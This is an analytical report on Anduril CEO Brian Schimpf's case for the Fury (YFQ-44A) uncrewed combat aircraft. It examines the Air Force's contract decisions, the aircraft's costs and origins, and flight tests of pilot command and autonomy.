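# Brian Schimpf on collaborative combat aircraft and Anduril's Fury (YFQ-44A)

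## Who Brian Schimpf is and what the Fury is for

Brian Schimpf is an engineer who co-founded the US weapons company Anduril Industries in 2017 and has been its chief executive since then. Anduril builds the Fury, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its piloted fighters. The Air Force calls this kind of jet a collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and a rival, General Atomics, to build prototypes, and in June 2026 it gave both companies production contracts, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). The Fury prototype is designated YFQ-44A, and the production aircraft is the FQ-44A. Schimpf's military case for the aircraft rests on pilot safety, numbers and deterrence, with deterrence the weakest of the three arguments.

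### Schimpf and Luckey

Schimpf joined Palantir, which sells data software to governments, straight from Cornell. He stayed about ten years and rose to director of engineering. *Inside Anduril*, a *Fortune* profile (Garfinkle, 2026), describes how he spent his first months at Anduril living out of a trailer in the California desert and writing code for Sentry, a solar-powered tower that monitors the border with cameras and radar. Lattice, the software platform Anduril now uses to combine sensor data and direct its uncrewed systems, grew out of Sentry.

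Palmer Luckey, the better-known founder, created the Oculus virtual-reality headset and sold the company behind it to Facebook. Luckey supports Donald Trump, while Schimpf calls himself a "minority-opinion Democrat." Luckey told Garfinkle that the founders never considered anyone but Schimpf for chief executive, and Matt Grimm, another founder, remembers telling Schimpf that the rest had agreed to defer to him.

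The press often conflates Schimpf's views with Palmer Luckey's. The line about "one guy" commanding a hundred aircraft is Luckey's, from CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military* in May 2025. In the remarks CBS published from Schimpf that month, he didn't say how many aircraft one person could command.

### What a CCA is, and who is in charge of it

In *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, describes CCAs as large jet-powered aircraft whose software would work with human pilots and take direction from them. Possible missions include air combat, ground attack, jamming and reconnaissance, although the program's first round, Increment 1, focuses mainly on air-to-air combat. Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA would cost roughly a third as much as a crewed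 fighter. In 2023 one official described a notional fleet of 1,000, two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. The rationale is that the Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s while China has built long-range missiles and dense air defenses, and a larger force of crewed and uncrewed aircraft might overwhelm those defenses.

A CCA flies itself, unlike older military drones, which a person flies remotely. In January 2025 Schimpf told David George, a partner at the venture firm a16z and an investor in Anduril, that a Predator, the best-known US armed drone, "is still flown by a guy with a joystick." The firm published their conversation as *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025). Flying by joystick requires at least one person per aircraft and a radio link that an enemy can jam. Schimpf wanted to be able to tell a team of drones to search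 an area for ships and report back. The drones would plan their own routes, run their own target recognition and redistribute the work if some of them went down.

Two kinds of software make this possible. Flight autonomy handles takeoff, steering, safety and landing. Mission autonomy turns a task set by a person into tactics, such as where to search and how to position the aircraft. The person who sets the task in flight, usually a fighter pilot, is called the quarterback, after the player who directs the attack in American football.

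The Air Force calls the arrangement semi-autonomous, meaning that the aircraft flies itself and carries out tasks that a human sets. The Pentagon also uses the word for weapons, with a narrower meaning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon, or one with a human in the loop, engages only targets that a human operator has selected. This includes a homing missile if a person picked the target. According to the *Defense Primer* (2024), operators watch a weapon with a human on the loop and can halt an engagement, while a weapon with a human out of the loop selects and engages targets on its own once someone has activated it. US policy does not prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop, contrary to a number of news reports, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026).

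An Air Force officer who calls the Fury semi-autonomous is telling listeners how it flies, but nothing definite about how it fires. The "loop" phrases are also unclear. In September 2023 Andrew Van Timmeren, a former F-22 pilot who had become Anduril's director of air dominance systems, said he wanted a human "on-the-loop" of the Fury, meaning someone giving mission command from outside the cockpit. His definition covers where the person sits, but not whether the aircraft must wait for approval before it shoots. A writer at Just Security complained in July 2026 that people routinely conflate the Pentagon's terms. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), would ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. That is the better question for a CCA, since the answer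 can differ for steering, searching and firing on the same flight.

### From training opponent to combat aircraft

The Fury began at Blue Force Technologies, not Anduril. Blue Force, a North Carolina company of about 90 people, conceived it in the late 2010s as a low-flying reconnaissance drone called Grackle. The Air Force had no requirement for one, but after a briefing someone in the hallway suggested that the company look at "adversary air," which means playing the enemy in training. TWZ's *The Rise Of Fury*, from September 2023, tells this history at length.

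By Blue Force's figures, the Air Force alone needed around 100,000 adversary sorties a year, and contractors mostly flew them in old jets that could not imitate a modern stealth fighter. Blue Force wanted the Fury to look something like a Chinese J-20 on an F-35 pilot's displays and to cost under $5,000 per flight hour, compared with about $36,000 for an F-35A.

Blue Force planned for one operator on the ground to supervise four to eight Furies, load prewritten "plays" into them and step in with a few predefined commands. The quarterback idea therefore predates Anduril's purchase of the company. Anduril announced the purchase on September 7, 2023, and began to pitch the Fury as a multi-mission combat aircraft.

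Most of the published numbers still go back to the training design:

| Characteristic | Published figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length and wingspan | about 20 ft and 17 ft, roughly half the size of an F-16 | Blue Force design, in TWZ |
| Maximum takeoff weight | around 5,000 lb | Blue Force target |
| Engine | one business-jet turbofan, 4,000 lb thrust class | Blue Force design |
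| Top speed | about Mach 0.95 | Blue Force target |
| Ceiling | 50,000 ft | Blue Force target |
| Turning loads | up to 9 g briefly, 4.5 g sustained at about 20,000 ft | Blue Force target |
| Internal payload | up to 400 lb of sensors or jammers | Blue Force design |
| Combat radius | more than 700 nautical miles | Air Force graphic, May 2025, for both CCA prototypes |

Van Timmeren said in September 2023 that the expected size and performance had not changed. *Anduril FQ-44 Fury* (Parsch, 2025), a reference entry last updated in June 2026, repeats the dimensions, speed and ceiling as estimates and puts question marks next to weight and range. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages fighter programs for the Air Force, told reporters that month that the prototype and production versions are "fundamentally the same aircraft," but said the designs had evolved. The table therefore gives a decent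 idea of what kind of aircraft the Fury is but is a poor guide to the version squadrons will receive.

Combat radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out, do its job and still get home. Aviation Today (2025) compared the Air Force's figure for the Fury, 700-plus nautical miles, with 670 for the F-35A and 590 for the F-22. The margin over the F-35A could therefore be as small as about 5 percent. Mark Shushnar, Anduril's vice president for autonomous airpower, claimed in June 2026 that the aircraft "significantly exceeds" the radius of current crewed fighters. That may be true, but only if its actual radius is well above 700 nautical miles. The Air Force graphic that gave the 700-plus figure also described the Fury's stealth as comparable to the F-35's (Military Times, 2025) and listed its top speed as classified (Defense One, 2025).

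The stealth figure calls for caution because the Fury has no internal weapons bay and carries its missiles outside (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A Fury CCA is Now in Production*, 2026), and external weapons generally make an aircraft easier to see on radar. Anduril has since begun to look beyond air combat. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions* (D'Urso, 2026) describes checks that several ground-attack weapons fit the airframe.

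### What Schimpf told CBS

In May 2025 CBS published an interview in which Schimpf showed a *60 Minutes* crew the Fury in its hangar. No outlet had seen the aircraft up close before. He first pointed out that it has no cockpit, seat, or stick and rudder. He called it "an autonomous fighter jet" with software that can "sense and understand everything going on in the airspace" and react to it, working with a quarterback. In combat, the Furies would fly ahead of the piloted aircraft, detect enemies earlier and "be able to engage." CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet* describes the purpose as protecting the pilots behind them.

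The Air Force's preference for putting a cheaper, uncrewed aircraft in front makes sense, because the aircraft there sees first and also gets shot at first. Schimpf's claim about the software is more doubtful. The Fury had not flown when he made it, and he conceded in the same interview that Anduril was still "proving out the aircraft" and using simulations to work out how anyone would fight with it. No aircraft understands everything in its airspace, least of all when an enemy is trying to deceive it, a difficulty Schimpf had stressed to George four months earlier. More than a year later, Parsch could find no published details of the Fury's planned sensors. The Aviationist describes a much more modest role for the first CCAs, which would take routine tasks off the crewed fighters and put more aircraft into the fight, while harder skills such as dodging missiles wait for later generations.

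"Engage" is also ambiguous, because Schimpf did not say who would approve the shot. CBS says in its narration that "No operator is required" for Anduril's weapons in general, but those are the network's words, and they fit awkwardly with his quarterback comparison.

### Fewer pilots at risk, and more aircraft

The safety argument is the simplest of the three, and it is obviously right up to a point, because nobody is aboard a Fury when an enemy shoots it down. In the January 2025 conversation, George asked whether an autonomous aircraft might be more humane than putting a fighter pilot in the line of fire. Schimpf agreed that "we're not going to want to put US troops at risk."

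But a CCA flies with a pilot nearby. The Air Force has told Congress that it sees the aircraft as enhancing crewed fighters, not replacing them. The Fury makes a given mission less dangerous for the pilot. If commanders respond by sending pilots on missions they would previously have ruled out, some of that safety gain is lost.

Schimpf has the better case on numbers. If one person must fly each drone by hand, a bigger fleet needs more operators, and software that handles routes and formations removes that requirement. The ratios under discussion are modest, however. The Air Force's notional plan pairs two CCAs with each fighter, and Blue Force's figure of four to eight assumed an operator at a ground console who was not also flying an airplane. Both are far below Luckey's hundred. As of September 2026, the Fury had flown alongside F-35s, but Anduril was still working toward a true demonstration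 of teaming, according to Newdick (2026) in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*.

Adding aircraft to a pilot's team also leaves the pilot less attention for each one. Jamming, which Schimpf gives as a reason for autonomy, can cut the link the pilot would use to supervise them. Schimpf's answer to George was to automate the mechanical basics first, "make it very predictable," and add sophistication as trust grows. This gradual approach is sensible, but it delays much of the gain in scale.

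### Does a cheaper fight deter?

Schimpf's third argument is that these aircraft make war less likely. He told George that it is "a pretty good deterrent" for the United States to be able to say, "I have this capability, and I've reduced my political cost of engaging." He said autonomy, "if done well," would have a stabilizing effect by making it harder for anyone to get their way by force.

The mechanism is credibility, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. An adversary may doubt that an American president would accept pilot deaths for the sake of a distant ally. Taking pilots out of the most dangerous position makes the threat easier to believe.

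But lowering the cost of war also gives a government more reason to use force when nobody is threatening anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values the defense of an ally at 10 and expects a war to cost it 12. A shrewd adversary won't believe its promise to fight. If the cost falls to 8, the promise becomes believable, which is Schimpf's point. But the government now also has a reason to use force in a lesser quarrel that it values at 9, which it would have left alone at a cost of 12. Schimpf himself supplied the premise for this objection moments after making the deterrence argument, when he said of Vladimir Putin and leaders like him, "If the cost is worth it, they're going to do it." He meant it as a warning about bad actors, but it's a general claim about costs that also applies to Washington, and to Beijing once China has comparable aircraft. George, whose firm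 has money in Anduril, did not press the point.

The best reply on Schimpf's behalf is that a president deciding whether to go to war weighs more than pilots' lives. In a war with China, the opponent that drives much of the Air Force's planning, a president would still face lost ships, struck bases and the danger of escalation. The fighter behind the Fury would also still have a pilot, so a CCA could hardly make that war look low-risk. This is a good answer to the fear that the Fury will make Washington more willing to enter a great-power war, but it also shrinks the deterrent benefit, because if the Fury barely lowers the political risk of fighting, it barely makes the threat to fight more credible. The reply offers little reassurance about weaker opponents, who can do less damage in return, so the risk to pilots may be a large share of what holds a government back.

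Schimpf could make a stronger argument, because deterrence can also work by making an attack likely to fail. He mentioned giving such systems to allies so that "they can defend themselves." Luckey makes the same argument when he says he wants allies to be "prickly porcupines." An invader expects heavier losses against a well-armed defender, however people in Washington feel about casualties. The temptation remains, since an ally can also attack with the systems it buys, but this argument doesn't depend on making war politically easier for the United States.

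Later in the same conversation, Schimpf said that being able to keep fighting is also a deterrent, probably one of the best. He said that in war games the United States pretty consistently runs out of key munitions in about eight days, and that an adversary who knows this can plan to outlast it. By this reasoning, the Fury deters if Anduril can build it quickly, in quantity and at a price the Air Force will keep paying.

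## How Anduril won a place in the Air Force program

The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes in April 2024 and awarded both companies production contracts in June 2026. Schimpf says Anduril won because it could build faster and more cheaply than the established contractors. The evidence on speed is good, though weaker than Anduril suggests. There is little evidence on price because the Air Force has classified what it pays.

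### Schimpf's advice to Congress

On September 20, 2023, thirteen days after Anduril announced its purchase of Blue Force, Schimpf told a House subcommittee how he thought the Pentagon should buy weapons (Schimpf, 2023, *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence*). He said companies should compete with working products, in "bake-offs", rather than with written proposals. He wanted the Pentagon to follow each competition quickly with a sizable production contract and to reopen large programs often so that new bidders get a chance. He also argued that weapons cost less when companies develop them with their own money than when the government reimburses their costs.

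The advice describes Anduril's own business, which develops products partly at its own expense and sells them as cheap and quick to build. It therefore needs checking, though Anduril's interest doesn't make it wrong. Outside analysts liked much the same things about the CCA program. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, praises the Air Force for keeping the competition open and taking a chance on a newcomer.

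### From five companies to two

In January 2024 the Air Force gave initial design contracts to Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, according to the Congressional Research Service. Schimpf discussed the program at an a16z summit before the Air Force next narrowed the field. In a16z's *Securing America's Future* (2024), a transcript posted on March 5, he said that the government could afford only one supplier for something like the F-35, but that it could support several for this class of aircraft, which would give more companies a reason to invest.

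On April 24, the U.S. Air Force cut the field from five companies to two. It announced in *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards* that Anduril and General Atomics would build and test aircraft close to the production design, and that the other three companies could still bid for the production contract. CSIS pointed out that those three would have to pay for two or more years of development themselves, while the government largely funded the two winners.

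In a company statement, Schimpf said, "There is no time to waste on business as usual" (Anduril, 2024). He also said Anduril was proud to open the way for other non-traditional defense companies to compete for large programs.

Neither company's CCA prototype had flown by the April decision, so it wasn't a bake-off in Schimpf's sense. The Air Force was betting on designs and on the companies behind them. Schimpf used the word "bet" himself about a week after the November 2024 election, in a conversation with Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital, a large investor in Anduril. In Lux Capital's *The future of defense manufacturing with Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf*, he called the award "probably the biggest single mover" in getting people to take the company seriously. That is easy to believe, since Anduril had beaten Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for work on one of the Air Force's top priorities.

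He added that the Air Force had seen that Anduril could do things "cheaper on a faster schedule." In 2024 this was still a forecast. General Atomics, the long-established maker of the Predator and Reaper drones, also met the Air Force's requirements, so the award doesn't show that only a newcomer could do the job cheaply.

### Production first, contract second

Anduril announced on March 24, 2026, that it had started building the Fury at Arsenal-1, its new factory in Ohio. The Aviationist reported that the company had spent nearly $1 billion on the site. Anduril did not yet have a production contract for the Fury, so Schimpf's principle of spending your own money first carried some real risk here. But Anduril also plans to build missiles and other drones at the factory, and could have used it without the Fury.

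The contracts followed on June 17, four months ahead of the Air Force's schedule. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman had been able to bid again. Colonel Helfrich said the Air Force based its choice on schedule, cost and performance. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* reports that the contracts cover the first three lots, or batches, and that the two companies will have "equal opportunity" to win orders within them.

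This round came closer to a bake-off, since both winners had aircraft flying. But Helfrich also said that the Air Force will not open later Increment 1 lots to other companies, which must wait for Increment 2, the next round of the program. Schimpf had asked for a prompt production contract, more than one supplier, and frequent reopening to new bidders. He got the first two, and the lack of reopening now protects Anduril and the other winner from new competitors in Increment 1.

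Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, argues that a split purchase lowers the risk in a program that is still deep in development, and that two very different designs give commanders more options. But aircraft get cheaper to build as a factory gains practice, and splitting the orders gives each factory less of it. To use an invented figure, if each doubling of output cut the cost of the next aircraft by 15 percent, two factories splitting the orders evenly would each be one doubling behind where a single factory would be, and their next aircraft would cost about 18 percent more. Competition would have to save at least that much to offset the added cost of a second supplier.

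### How many aircraft, and for how much

The Air Force's targets have grown since 2024. The latest, from Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, is 500 drones by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). Each target includes both companies' aircraft.

| When stated | Target | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | more than 100 ordered or delivered by September 2029 | CSIS |
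| June 2026 | more than 150 by the end of the decade | DefenseScoop |
| September 2026 | at least 500 in service by 2032 | DefenseScoop |
| April 2024 and June 2026 | about 1,000 eventually | U.S. Air Force |

For fiscal 2027, the Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy its first production CCAs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reports a further $150 million for advance purchases for 2028. The Air Force separately requested about $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion for research and development, with the figure varying by source.

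The budget documents don't give the number of aircraft. Travis Sharp, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, estimated about 30 in DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027* (2026). He used the old price estimate of around $30 million per aircraft and rounded the number down because early aircraft usually cost more.

The Air Force has also not disclosed the value of the June contracts, the size of each lot or how it will divide the orders. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) gives an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft, but that is just 150 times $30 million and adds no new information about the price.

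The unit cost is classified. Helfrich told reporters in June 2026 that the program was beating its goal of less than a third of the price of an F-35, Aviation Week reported. According to CSIS, the Pentagon has recently paid $80 million to $110 million per F-35, so a third would be about $27 million to $37 million. Helfrich has also said the program is doing "much better" than the early estimate. He may well be right, but outsiders can't calculate the unit cost from that.

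### Why the Fury should be cheap to build

Schimpf's argument about cost starts with design. He told Wolfe in November 2024 that American weapons had become "artisanal products" that workers often make by hand, and that a company can't fix this later if it didn't design for manufacturing from the start. His main example was Anduril's Barracuda missile, which he said takes about 95 percent less tooling and time to assemble. He said Anduril presses the missile's outer shell the way manufacturers make acrylic bathtubs.

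For the Fury, the argument rests on parts that require no breakthrough, such as a commercial business-jet engine and landing gear that ordinary machine shops can make. A commercial engine spares the Air Force the cost of developing a new one, and civilian customers help keep its production line open. Simple landing gear lets Anduril take bids from many shops and replace a supplier that fails.

Schimpf thinks such suppliers also solve the problem of wartime production. If a defense company normally uses 5 percent of a supplier's capacity, he said, it can increase its orders twentyfold in a war. But the supplier would have to drop every other customer to fill those orders. It would also need its own materials and parts to keep arriving, and every other weapons maker would be trying to increase its orders at the same time.

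The savings are still plausible. CSIS complains that most talk of cheaper drones is about accepting lower performance and a shorter life, when contractors could instead become more efficient. Its example is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which a standard government cost model predicted would cost nearly $4 billion to develop. SpaceX spent about $400 million, including the cost of an earlier rocket. A rocket isn't a fighter, but the example shows that official cost models can be wrong by a factor of ten when a company works differently.

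It is harder to say how much of the Fury's saving is due to Anduril, because Blue Force had already chosen a business-jet engine when the aircraft was a training opponent. Anduril's contribution is more likely to be in the factory. In The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*, Anduril says the line can currently build up to 150 aircraft a year. If Sharp is right about 30 aircraft in the first year and the companies split them evenly, Anduril would build 15, a tenth of that capacity. The spare capacity would be valuable in a long war, but until orders grow, Anduril has to spread the cost of a big factory over a few aircraft.

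### Is $30 million "affordable mass"?

The Air Force uses "affordable mass" to mean having many aircraft at a total price it can afford. At $30 million, a CCA costs roughly a third as much as an F-35, so the phrase is fair if the F-35 is the comparison.

The price looks less fair compared with the Air Force's original target. CSIS notes that an earlier research program, which led to the CCA, aimed for $3 million an aircraft. At that price, the 2027 request would buy about 330 aircraft instead of 33. Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary in 2024, strongly opposed bringing back the $3 million target and estimated $25 million to $30 million. That is about what a Reaper drone costs and not far below the $34 million reported for older F-16s. CSIS doesn't say Kendall was wrong, since the right price depends on the sensors and weapons aboard. It worries that the Air Force would keep adding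 slightly better equipment for slightly more money, as it has with nearly every aircraft for 50 years.

Aircraft meant to provide mass also have to be affordable to lose, and Schimpf's own reasoning is an argument against the Fury on this point. At the a16z summit in early 2024, he complained that the United States was firing $2 million missiles at $100,000 drones. He told Wolfe that the answer to modern missiles was to field so many cheap things that they became "uneconomic targets." An enemy who shoots down a $30 million Fury with a $2 million missile destroys something worth 15 times as much as the missile. The Fury still makes sense if it takes a hit meant for an F-35 and its pilot, or if the enemy has few missiles to spare, but it costs far more than the drones in Ukraine. The Air Force seems to have recognized this problem, since officials have leaned toward less expensive aircraft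 for Increment 2.

The purchase price also leaves out the cost of keeping the aircraft for decades. Air Force officials expect to save money on this because pilots could practice with CCAs in simulators, so the real aircraft would fly less. In November 2025, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask how the Air Force would store, transport and maintain hundreds of large drones. As of April 2026, the Air Force had not decided where to base them, who would maintain them or how to train those people, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). Any estimate of the lifetime cost is a guess until the Air Force makes those decisions.

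Cheaper aircraft don't make the Air Force cheaper if it buys them in addition to everything else. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026) reports that the service wants 1,558 crewed fighters by 2035, up from 1,098 in May 2026, not counting CCAs. It also raises the question of what the Air Force assumed about CCAs when it set the goal. If a thousand CCAs don't reduce the need for crewed fighters, then at Kendall's upper estimate they add $30 billion in spending before operating costs. The extra combat power may be worth it, but the Air Force should then defend the program as a way to get more combat power by spending more.

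### How fast was Anduril?

Anduril often says that the aircraft went from a clean-sheet design to its first flight in 556 days. It first flew on October 31, 2025, and 556 days before that was April 23, 2024, the day before the Air Force announced its choice. The figure is therefore a good measure of the time from award to flight, but "clean-sheet" is misleading because Blue Force had conceived the Fury in the late 2010s and Anduril had owned the design since September 2023. The first flight came 785 days after that purchase was announced.

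Anduril surely did a great deal of new engineering in between, since a training opponent and a combat aircraft have different requirements. But Schimpf told Wolfe that Anduril buys companies when doing so can "shave off two or three years."

General Atomics started on the same day as Anduril and also built on an earlier aircraft, the XQ-67A. Its prototype first flew on August 27, 2025, about two months before Anduril's. The reasons for the program's speed were therefore not unique to Anduril, and the Air Force's decision to fund two rivals at once probably helped.

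Production is the better part of Anduril's record. In his 2023 testimony, Schimpf promised systems that the company could produce at scale within 18 to 24 months. The Ohio line started up 23 months after the April 2024 award, and Ryan (2026), in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*, reported on July 31 that the first Ohio-built Fury had left the line. One aircraft isn't "at scale," so Schimpf missed his own target, but the pace is impressive by industry standards. Schimpf says it usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from a requirement to a tested weapon, and the F-35 took 23 years from contract to full-rate production. Even counting the Blue Force years, the Fury reached a production line in less than a decade.

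## What the flight tests show about pilot command

The Air Force ordered the Fury into production in June 2026, more than three months before a fighter pilot first directed one in the air. When an F-22 pilot did so in early October, the Fury carried out the orders with nobody flying it by remote control. This supports Schimpf's basic idea of a pilot who sets tasks for an aircraft that flies itself. But the test involved only one Fury, and the combat was simulated. There is much less evidence about how a pilot would manage several Furies, or what would happen if an enemy jammed the radio.

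### Who does what in flight

The pilot sets the task, mission autonomy chooses the tactics, and flight autonomy flies the aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how squadrons should use CCAs. He calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

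Schimpf described this middle layer to Wolfe in the November 2024 conversation that Lux Capital published. He said the software that plans an aircraft's flight has to manage "hundreds of decisions," such as whether the enemy will see the aircraft, where to point its sensors and how to get the best position for a shot. He thought this was very hard for a human pilot, and that putting the skill into software would make it available to many more people.

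These aims can conflict. The shortest route may pass an enemy radar. The Fury's own radar could find a target but also reveal the Fury's position. Flying closer improves the chance of a hit for both the Fury and the enemy. A pilot who orders a Fury to search an area hasn't specified how much danger it should accept. Planners can set some limits before takeoff, but the mission autonomy software has to determine the rest. The pilot therefore commands the goal, but many of the tactics depend on whoever wrote the software.

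### The first flights

The Fury first flew on October 31, 2025, from Anduril's facilities at Victorville, California. Jason Levin, an Anduril engineering executive, said nobody was flying it remotely with a stick and throttle (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). General Atomics initially flew its prototype from a ground control station, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Anduril officials said getting the software right first had taken longer but would let them test faster later.

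The results since then are mixed. General Atomics flew its aircraft with mission autonomy in early February 2026, perhaps three weeks before Anduril, but Anduril fired a missile in July and General Atomics in November. Who was first in each test doesn't prove much about the choice of starting point, since the tests also depended on software suppliers and the Air Force's schedule.

October's flight tested flight autonomy. The test of mission autonomy came on February 24, 2026, when the Fury used two competing systems in one flight. According to Anduril's account in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), the aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind, made by the software company Shield AI, took over and completed a series of test cards (written lists of things to try). Anduril's Lattice then took over and completed the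 same cards before the aircraft landed.

This was good evidence that the Air Force can change the mission software without changing the aircraft, but weaker evidence about fighting ability. Jensen compared the early work to teaching a student pilot, with questions such as "Can you stay in your space?" and whether the software could avoid other aircraft. Anduril says Lattice flew a more complex mission on the Fury in March, as Prus reports in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*.

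In April, Jensen's unit took the Fury to a simulated forward base at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* describes how its members did the checks, loaded and unloaded weapons, and gave the aircraft tasks while it taxied and flew. In TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*, Jensen said a "warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" had controlled every sortie. An Anduril engineer later said the company had trained the operators and maintainers within a week. If ordinary airmen can learn the system that quickly, the Fury doesn't need its designers on hand to fly. But in none of these sorties did a fighter pilot direct the Fury from the cockpit of another aircraft.

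### From a missile shot to an F-22's orders

In July 2026 a Fury fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Before the shot, testers flew the Fury with inert missiles to check its handling, then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon. They used a simulation to confirm that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

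Accounts differ on whether the missile had a live warhead. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson called the missile inert. *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) says the colored bands on it seemed to indicate a live warhead, though the picture was poor. The spokesperson was in a better position to know. Either way, the test showed that the Fury can launch a missile in flight on a human operator's decision, but it couldn't show whether the aircraft can find and hit an enemy that is trying to escape.

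The Fury also flew in formation with an F-35A in July, on one of the flights Anduril disclosed in September. The F-35 pilot didn't command the Fury. Flying close to a crewed fighter is still a necessary step toward pilot command, because no pilot will want to direct an aircraft that might collide with theirs.

About a year before the Fury test, on October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone, over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The October 2026 test showed that a fighter pilot could also direct one of the two drones the Air Force is buying.

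In that test, the F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A," according to the Air Force (quoted in D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The Fury's onboard software interpreted the orders and carried them out in real time. The test combined real maneuvers with simulated combat tasks. The choice of the F-22 mattered because the Air Force plans to pair its CCAs with that fighter first.

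"High-level" could cover an order to fly to a certain place or an order to intercept a group of aircraft, and the second leaves far more to the software. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) also doesn't specify whose mission autonomy the Fury was using. The test shows that a pilot can direct a Fury from an F-22, but outsiders can't tell from it how much tactical judgment the software exercised.

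### One mission, step by step

An F-22 pilot might want two Furies to fly ahead, look for enemy aircraft and shoot if a person approves. The table shows the evidence for each step from test reports published up to early December 2026.

| Step | Who or what does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set a patrol area and limits before takeoff | Human planners | Anduril showed this with smaller jets in 2024 |
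| Take off and fly to a set point | Flight autonomy | Shown with the Fury |
| Join the fighter | Both kinds of software | Shown beside an F-35, without orders from its pilot |
| Give the search order | F-22 pilot | Shown with one Fury |
| Search as a pair and track the enemy | Mission autonomy | One Fury performed simulated combat tasks; no reported search by a pair |
| Fire after approval | Human operator, then the aircraft | One missile fired at a digital target |
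| Carry on safely if the radio link fails | Both kinds of software | No reported Fury test |
| Return and land | Flight autonomy | Shown with the Fury |

There is some evidence for most of the individual steps, but it comes from different flights. The missile shot and the F-22 test were months apart. Completing all eight steps in one mission is a harder test, because small failure rates compound. If each step worked 95 percent of the time and failures were independent, the whole mission would succeed about 66 percent of the time.

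The next opportunity to combine them is Emerald Flag, an exercise that both companies' aircraft were due to join in December 2026. The Air Force has promised only "limited details" afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Limiting disclosure makes sense for a combat aircraft, but public evidence may lag well behind what the Air Force knows.

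### When the radio link fails

Schimpf argues for autonomy partly because of jamming. If jammed, an aircraft with flight autonomy should be able to keep flying and land without a pilot's help, but it is harder to decide what it should do about its unfinished task.

If every Fury goes home when it loses contact, an enemy can remove them from the battle by jamming their links. If they carry on, the pilot can't correct a mistake or call off the mission. A sensible compromise might let a Fury finish a search and report once it regains contact, but require it to leave the area after a set time. The right rule depends on the mission, though. A pilot who has just spotted a friendly aircraft in the search area would want the Fury to stop at once, but a jammer would block that order.

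The U.S. Air Force said in its July statement that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times." A Fury whose communications are jammed can't meet that description in the usual sense, because it can stay within limits someone set earlier but can't receive new orders or new approval to fire.

Anduril acknowledged this gap in September 2024, when it flew defense reporters to West Texas and demonstrated Lattice on four small jets. "Perfect GPS and perfect comms is not reality," said Diem Salmon, then its vice president of air dominance and strike, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*. Salmon said Anduril would test such problems much more as the software matured. It may have done so since, but the reports of the Fury flights describe no test in which the link failed, so there is no public evidence from the Fury itself for one of Schimpf's main reasons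 for autonomy.

### How much can one pilot manage?

In the Texas demonstration, one technician directed all four jets with a few spoken phrases and a keyboard. Planners had set a boundary and chosen behaviors beforehand, and the software prompted for permission at important moments. Kevin Chlan, a former Navy fighter pilot at Anduril, said that nobody in an F-22 wants to instruct each robot separately: "You want to be able to give teams intent."

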